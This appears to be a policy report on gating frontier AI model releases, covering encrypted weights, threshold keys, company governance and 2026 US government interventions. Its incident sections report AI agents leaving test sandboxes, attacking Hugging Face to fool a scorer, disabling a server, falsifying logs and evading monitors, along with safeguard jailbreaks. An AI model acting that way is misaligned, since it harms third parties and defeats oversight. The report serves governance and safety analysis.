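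Security also depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that if a developer uses its cloud provider's key service, the most convenient choice, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the policy with a simple edit and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine avoids this risk but is hard to build well. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND recommends that the key stay inside the trusted execution environment for models that top state attackers might want to steal.

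A government that ran the key service could enforce a veto itself. With such a service, it could have carried out the June export-control order without Anthropic's cooperation. But an agency that held the data keys for several frontier models would be a major target for spies. If the agency also obtained the encrypted files, it could run the models itself, which developers have good reason not to allow.

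It seems better for the authority to hold only the key that signs release records. The data key can then stay inside the protected environment, as RAND recommends, where the software releases it only after verifying a signed release record. The authority can then forbid a release without being able to read the weights. Anthropic's post mentions a related setup where other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers, though as a way to protect confidential data.

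Under joint custody, the developer and the government would both have to sign before the model could be released. Either could therefore block the release, and a dispute between them could leave the hospitals without their model.

Several states could share control in the same way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, argues that FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. A state might accept limits on its own chips if it could verify that its rivals' chips had the same limits. Shared keys would also stop any one government from vetoing releases on its own. But the states would have to agree on who signs, and each would have to trust hardware that probably comes from another state's supplier.

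Under all these arrangements, the developer starts with an unencrypted copy of the weights because it trained the model. If it keeps one, only its promise prevents it from releasing the model without authorisation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one exists or training the model inside a trusted execution environment, but they treat both as outside their design. Attestation cannot prove that a company has no spare copy. Training inside a trusted execution environment would be more convincing, but the whole training cluster would need that protection, and the developer's researchers would have to do their later work on the model through the same controlled software.

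### Three signatures out of five

A threshold key lets several bodies share control without giving each of them a veto. Suppose the secret key is a number *s*, and the designers want any three of five holders to be able to use it. A computer picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and defines a curve:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Holder 1 receives *f*(1), holder 2 receives *f*(2), and so on up to holder 5. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate *s*. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would use *s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3). If *s* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, their shares are 10, 15 and 22, and 30 − 45 + 22 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about *s*. In the safer versions, each holder computes part of a signature and nobody puts the whole key together.

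Now assume that each holder has a 5% chance of failing when a legitimate request arrives, because its computers are down, say, or its staff wrongly refuse. The release fails only if at least three of the five holders do:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%. The same sum applies to an attacker who needs three keys and has a 5% chance of compromising each one. Other arrangements shift the risk from one column to the other:

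| Signatures needed | Legitimate release blocked | Unauthorised release possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft very hard but blocks more than a fifth of legitimate releases. Requiring three of five makes theft harder than relying on a single keyholder, and blocks fewer legitimate releases. Four of five might be wiser when the weights could not be recalled once handed over.

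These figures hold only if the failures are independent. If three of the five holders are agencies of the same government, one order from that government can produce or withhold three signatures. If those agencies act as a single body with a 5% chance of failure, both risks go back to 5%. The other two holders make no difference, because they can neither release a model by themselves nor stop the three agencies from doing so.

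Shared hardware weakens the scheme in a similar way. Five holders in five countries might all keep their shares in the same make of security device. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the device exposes all the shares, the chance of an unauthorised release rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and recruiting more holders with the same device can't bring it below 1%. Holders can also share a source of error in their judgement. If all five sign because they have read the same mistaken test report, the extra signatures add no independent check.

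The risk also grows over time, because an attacker can keep a stolen share while trying to get others. If the 5% is a yearly risk and nobody notices the thefts, each holder has a 22.6% chance of having lost its share after five years, and there is about an 8% chance that an attacker has three or more. Regularly replacing all the shares makes the old ones useless, so an attacker has to start again.

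### What the lock cannot reach

The five holders rely on a signature from a chip to know where the data key is going. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one, and the key service would send it the data key, even if all five holders had acted carefully. Independent certification of the hardware can reduce this risk, but the holders would still depend on the chip maker.

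The protection also has gaps. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use) and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Excluding physical attacks is a problem in the hospitals' case because the customer has the machine in its own building. Researchers have broken the protection on hardware that was already in commercial use.

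A thief who extracted the unencrypted weights even once could copy them to machines that never contact the key service. The expiry date and the five signatures would have no effect on those copies, just as they would have none on models that are already public. New chips with built-in checks would not close this route quickly because, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

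## What do OpenAI and Anthropic enforce now, and what would they have to adopt?

A lock on the weights protects little unless the developer installs it and destroys any unlocked copy. OpenAI and Anthropic already run strict technical controls, and some would fit into a release gate with little change. But the companies run these controls themselves, and under each company's safety policy, its own executives decide whether to release a model.

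### Controls on customers

Usage policies are contracts, so they can forbid almost any use but can't prevent it by themselves. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and to research on AI's effects on society.

The technical controls begin with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's online policy history (2026), the company planned in October 2024 to build a classifier that updates its score as the model writes, so that it can cut an answer short. In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

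OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for Astra, including training the model to refuse, running classifiers around it, and later searching for abuse that got through. On test prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the safeguards depend heavily on the classifiers, but OpenAI's post gives no comparable figure for them.

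Vetted access mostly means relaxing these controls for customers the company trusts. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and in 2024 it planned to judge such partners by how trustworthy they were and whether their work was beneficial. Project Glasswing was stricter, because customers outside the programme could not buy Mythos Preview even with the safeguards on. OpenAI has run a trusted-access scheme for cyber work since February. A programme named Daybreak Blue was to give more defenders access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions after the first small group of testers.

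OpenAI also tightens the limits for accounts it considers risky by having Astra refuse a broader range of their requests. The hospital tester, an ordinary subscriber and a suspected criminal could therefore use the same model under three different sets of limits.

All this depends on identity checks, which connect an account to a person or a firm. They don't show who is using the account, and a check designed for cyber work may not record what an authority later wants to know, such as nationality. The limits also restrict people the companies want to help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to close security holes.

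The companies also control how their weights are protected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Anthropic's non-binding plans from 2024 called for several people to authorise any access to weights, and for that access to be time-limited. However, since May 2025 Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its current security standard has to stop. The company argued that the dangers it was guarding against at the time didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model, but such theft would matter a great deal for a release gate.

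### Who signs off a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its scaling policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the dangers other developers' models already create, which Anthropic calls marginal risk.

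Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish criticism of the company, but they can't block a release, and their comments may arrive after the decision.

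Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Astra tested this procedure. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level and that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. The delay was expensive, but OpenAI had set the threshold itself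 and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI can also decide not to release a model. At the end of September, it pulled a model release after widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), and GPT-6.1 looked likely to be late.

Voluntary rules can change quickly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July. Some changes gave outsiders more influence. Since April, for example, the Trust has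 been able to demand an external review. But an authority that relied on the policy would have had to keep checking which version was in force.

### Agents that left the test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, could hack. The test environment was designed to keep AI agents off the internet and away from each other. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

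OpenAI invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to examine what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

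According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator control of one computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to OpenAI's failure to act on earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cyber test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal server and switched it off. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

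So the monitoring worked, at least in part, but people decided to carry on. OpenAI has since tightened the rule. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alarms now go to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to failing closed, although people still have to pause the activity themselves.

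Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it reported three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, and it found a fourth in August. A single outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's September assessment gives the consequences:

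| Model under test | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
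| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |

The last of these dated from January, so nobody at Anthropic had noticed it for about seven months. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A second search, of about 481 million, found no further cases as serious.

Both companies argue that the safeguards on their commercial products would have prevented most of this. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that its production safeguards would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The companies ran these tests themselves, though a cyberattack classifier would plausibly detect an attack that lasted many hours. But Anthropic's monitor for models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also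 accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

### Would a release gate have helped?

A gate on the release of models to customers would have made no difference, because the companies were testing the models and not supplying them to anyone. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. A gate might even have led to more tests of this kind, because an authority that wants to know the worst a model can do needs results from tests with the safeguards off.

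A gate on actions comes closer, since the agents' actions took effect on other people's computers. OpenAI could have required a valid permission for every connection out of the test environment. But the agents got round the controls it already had there by using an internal service that supplied software packages, and they could have got round a signature check there the same way. Hugging Face could have checked permissions at its end, but the agents were using real users' credentials, so it would have had to demand a token from every user or find a reliable way to tell agents from people.

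The best opportunity was probably the restart on 7 July. If the discovery of a compromised server had automatically cancelled the permission to run cyber tests, OpenAI would have needed a new signature to resume them. An outsider with no research deadline might have asked for more time. But the OpenAI leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know how significant the agents' communication was, and an outsider relying on their account wouldn't have known either.

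A much simpler gate would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Before each test, a program could have tried to reach the internet from inside the environment and refused to start the test if it succeeded, without any government having to sign anything. This check wouldn't help when testers provide internet access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a separate incident with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

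### Seven changes, in order

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new version of GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers through a full release gate. The order of the changes matters because the authority can't sign for a model that nobody has identified, or recall one from servers the gate doesn't cover.

For each release, OpenAI would draw up a record with a digest of the weights, the safeguard settings, the tests and their results, and the intended customers. The authority would sign the record, and the servers would load only a model that matched it.

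The record has to include the safeguards because the same weights can behave very differently with different settings. For example, OpenAI's published results for Astra on one set of recent vulnerabilities reflect the access that Daybreak Blue users get, not the ordinary product. If the record identified only the weights, a company could test a model behind strict safeguards and then sell it with loose ones.

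Both companies already publish safety reports on named models. Anthropic has promised an analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. Its fuller Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each release. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's posts on Astra mention a record that a server checks before loading a model.

With this change, an urgent repair to a classifier could be delayed by 30 days if the authority took as long over each record as Anthropic allows its external reviewers. A sensible exception would let companies tighten safeguards immediately, without a signature. Loosening safeguards would still require one, and so would any change to the weights, because retraining can make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

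**Keys outside the product team's control.** The people who want to launch GPT-6 Cyber shouldn't be able to sign its release. Anthropic's 2024 plans for multi-party authorisation and the signature check in its proposed loader both follow this principle. OpenAI encrypts its checkpoints, but its safety overview doesn't name the keyholders. A full gate would require at least one necessary key to be held outside the company, which neither company has promised in these documents.

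An outside key can also cause outages. A signing service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If every session needed a fresh signature, customers would lose access to the model during those hours. Signatures that lasted a week would prevent most of these interruptions but could slow a recall.

**Coverage of internal use, updates and cloud partners.** OpenAI has moved furthest here. Its safety overview describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so staff can't start using an Astra-class model until it has been through the process. Since August, OpenAI has also monitored all use of Astra with tools, both inside and outside the company. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the use being monitored. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

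Anthropic makes a weaker promise about internal use. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Staff can use the model in the meantime.

Each update would need its own record. A cloud company that hosts the model would also need an enforcement point on its servers, or customers could use it to get a version the authority had refused. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major deployment partnerships, but only for consistency with Anthropic's own policy. OpenAI's posts on the Astra launch don't discuss cloud hosts.

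**A tested recall procedure.** Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that a recall is possible, but nobody had planned it as a test. In a drill, the authority would cancel a permission with little warning, and OpenAI would measure how long it took for all sessions to close, including those at cloud partners and inside other companies' products. The authority could then hold OpenAI to that time.

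Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a drill, and OpenAI's August post on new safeguards doesn't describe one. Drills would interrupt paying customers, so a company might run them on a small sample of its traffic, as long as the sample included every route to the model.

**Outside access to logs.** An authority needs to check for itself whether the gate worked. Both companies have given outsiders access after an incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. These terms are better, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily.

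Relying on invitations can also affect what investigators write. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls about the text. They stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal or contractual right to the logs wouldn't have to weigh that risk. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and accepts that a full one could take weeks or months.

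The models also have to be unable to alter the logs. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. The developer's first reading of a log can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, after more thorough analysis, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

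Anthropic has promised to keep central records of all critical AI development work, but for its own use. Trade secrets are the main obstacle to opening such records. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI limited METR's public report to thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. An authority could inspect logs on the company's premises and take away only its findings, much as METR did, but its staff would still learn things that competitors would pay for.

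**New contracts with customers and cloud companies.** The hospital tester would have to accept that GPT-6 Cyber might stop mid-job if the authority withdrew its permission. The tester would reasonably want notice or a refund, but a refund is better because a notice period would keep a dangerous model running. The contract with a cloud host would have to require the host to check the record, take part in drills and admit inspectors.

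OpenAI already warns Astra's users that safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If its misalignment monitor flags an API task, the task ends. Customers therefore have some experience with interruptions, but OpenAI still decides when to interrupt. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's posts on Astra make sales conditional on an outsider's permission.

**The board would have to adopt a rule that no executive can waive alone.** Someone at the company will always be able to order engineers to remove the check, so the rule would have to state that no executive has the authority to release a model without a valid record, and that only the board, with the outside keyholder's agreement, can make an exception.

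Neither company's procedure for approving releases works this way. Anthropic's does partly, since two people have to approve a release and the board has to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI has promised to revise its framework, but the August announcement focuses on monitoring, alignment and security and doesn't mention giving anyone a veto.

A board can also repeal its own rule, as Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause suggests. Requiring the outside keyholder to agree to any repeal would make the rule much harder to drop. But the directors would then give up the freedom to respond when a competitor releases something first, a freedom Anthropic wanted in February. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, but it recommends this for all frontier developers together and says it can't commit to its industry-wide recommendations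 alone.

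## Can the US government already stop a release?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given an outsider a veto, but in June 2026 the US government held up releases by both companies. It used export-control law to force Anthropic's newest models off the market, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The government asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies before anyone else. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, although it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A release gate could carry out either kind of decision.

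### Voluntary review

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models, though testing alone doesn't let officials keep a model off the market. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The department's testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI since the autumn), runs the tests. The centre's staff can evaluate models before public release, including in classified settings, and had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had been partners of the centre since 2024.

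President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how mandatory its testing programme should be. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model".

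In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was over the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, so the wait before public release could be much longer than a month.

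The order also states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

The limit only stops officials from citing that section as their legal basis for a licence. They can still use another law, and Trump expressly preserved every power that agencies already had. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer couldn't win a case by citing the ban on licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that even without the ban, Trump would have needed an existing or new statute to require permits lawfully, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had acted without one. Ten days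 after the signing, the Commerce Department turned to an existing statute.

### The export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

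Anthropic later explained the reason in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the restriction removed a capability that attackers could already get from other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government hasn't published any of its own.

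Anthropic's cooperation with the government before the launch didn't protect it from the directive to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government among the groups that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours before the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised its concerns.

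### How strong was the legal basis?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security described the method as ordinary but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

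Lutnick relied on two provisions in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

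The weakest point is probably the idea that using a model over the internet is an export. A foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has also been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

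The model must also count as "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick didn't identify that item. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also an odd basis for a licence requirement that covers a Canadian accountant or one of Anthropic's foreign engineers in California. Mayer Brown finds factual support in the public record for the fear that foreign intelligence services would want these models. That evidence would support a narrower order better than the worldwide one Lutnick issued.

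On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, objected on procedural grounds. They asked Lutnick whether his department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether officials had tested every developer's models against the same standard.

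No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The company dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A developer that received a similar letter now would face the same uncertainty, and would probably comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did.

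An order against sending model weights abroad would have a stronger legal basis, because the recipient would get a copy of the model. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The legal doubts are greatest for hosted access, which is how most customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

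On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

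The order covered two models, but it ended with promises about models Anthropic hadn't built yet. It also led Anthropic to work with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside the government's testers.

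### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

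OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

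The procedure was informal. OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to the company's description reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The memo leaves less doubt that officials could keep a customer out, but there is no public account of what their grounds would have been.

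Lutnick's part was to slow the whole release. He spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies agreed, even though the company had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials. The reports attribute the approval of individual customers to the government, not to Lutnick specifically.

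OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but wrote that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as the "strongest path to broader availability". That reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI thought refusing would have delayed the general release even more.

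After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly two days later. It had first shown officials the model about six weeks earlier. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light. A White House official rejected that phrase in a statement for Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that had led to "many changes". He didn't say what the changes were, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

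| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Licence requirement under export-control law | Request from two White House offices |
| Start | 12 June, three days after launch | 26 June, at launch |
| Customers allowed | None at first, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies at first |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties threatened | None reported |
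| End | Controls lifted 30 June, with conditions | General release 9 July |

### The secret framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. On 3 August the White House announced it had met its deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Companies outside the process would not see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

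Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

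A programmer couldn't turn this into a release gate without a test for "state-of-the-art" and a list of the officials whose signatures count. In June, two White House offices asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6, and then a cabinet secretary wanted more agencies to agree. The same could happen under a review by "various" officials, leaving the developer unsure when it had everyone's consent. A threshold key could handle several signatories, but someone would first have to name them and decide how many must sign.

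The logs and the secure storage are more useful, since they would limit who could steal or misuse a model during the review. Testing a nearly finished model is also sensible, because officials can examine the safeguards that customers will get. But by then the developer may have announced a release date and promised the model to customers, so a serious finding would come when a delay would be most disruptive.

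CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished while concerns about AI threats were growing. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, lists basic matters that outsiders still couldn't establish, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

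### Is this licensing?

Conner thinks the US government already licenses AI releases in practice, an argument he sets out most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, a licensing regime emerged from several steps taken together rather than from any single one, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never explicitly gave it that authority. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request, so that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

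People with quite different politics have concluded that the US already has something like a licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had been under an "informal" one since Mythos. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab spoke of backdoor licensing built from existing legal powers.

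A licensing system normally has a duty to apply, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead anyway. Anthropic faced all three in June, though only for two models and for less than three weeks. OpenAI did not have to apply and faced no announced penalty, so Conner's case depends on whether the export-control letter served as the penalty for everyone.

There is decent evidence that it did. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The binding order came within three days of the launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors don't like the idea that an official can switch off a company's main product.

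OpenAI might have accepted a staged release of GPT-5.6 anyway. It had been working with the administration on the model since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and Anthropic had itself chosen a staged release for Mythos Preview in April. The White House also denies that any approval exists, but that denial concerns formal permission, and a company can still need the government's goodwill.

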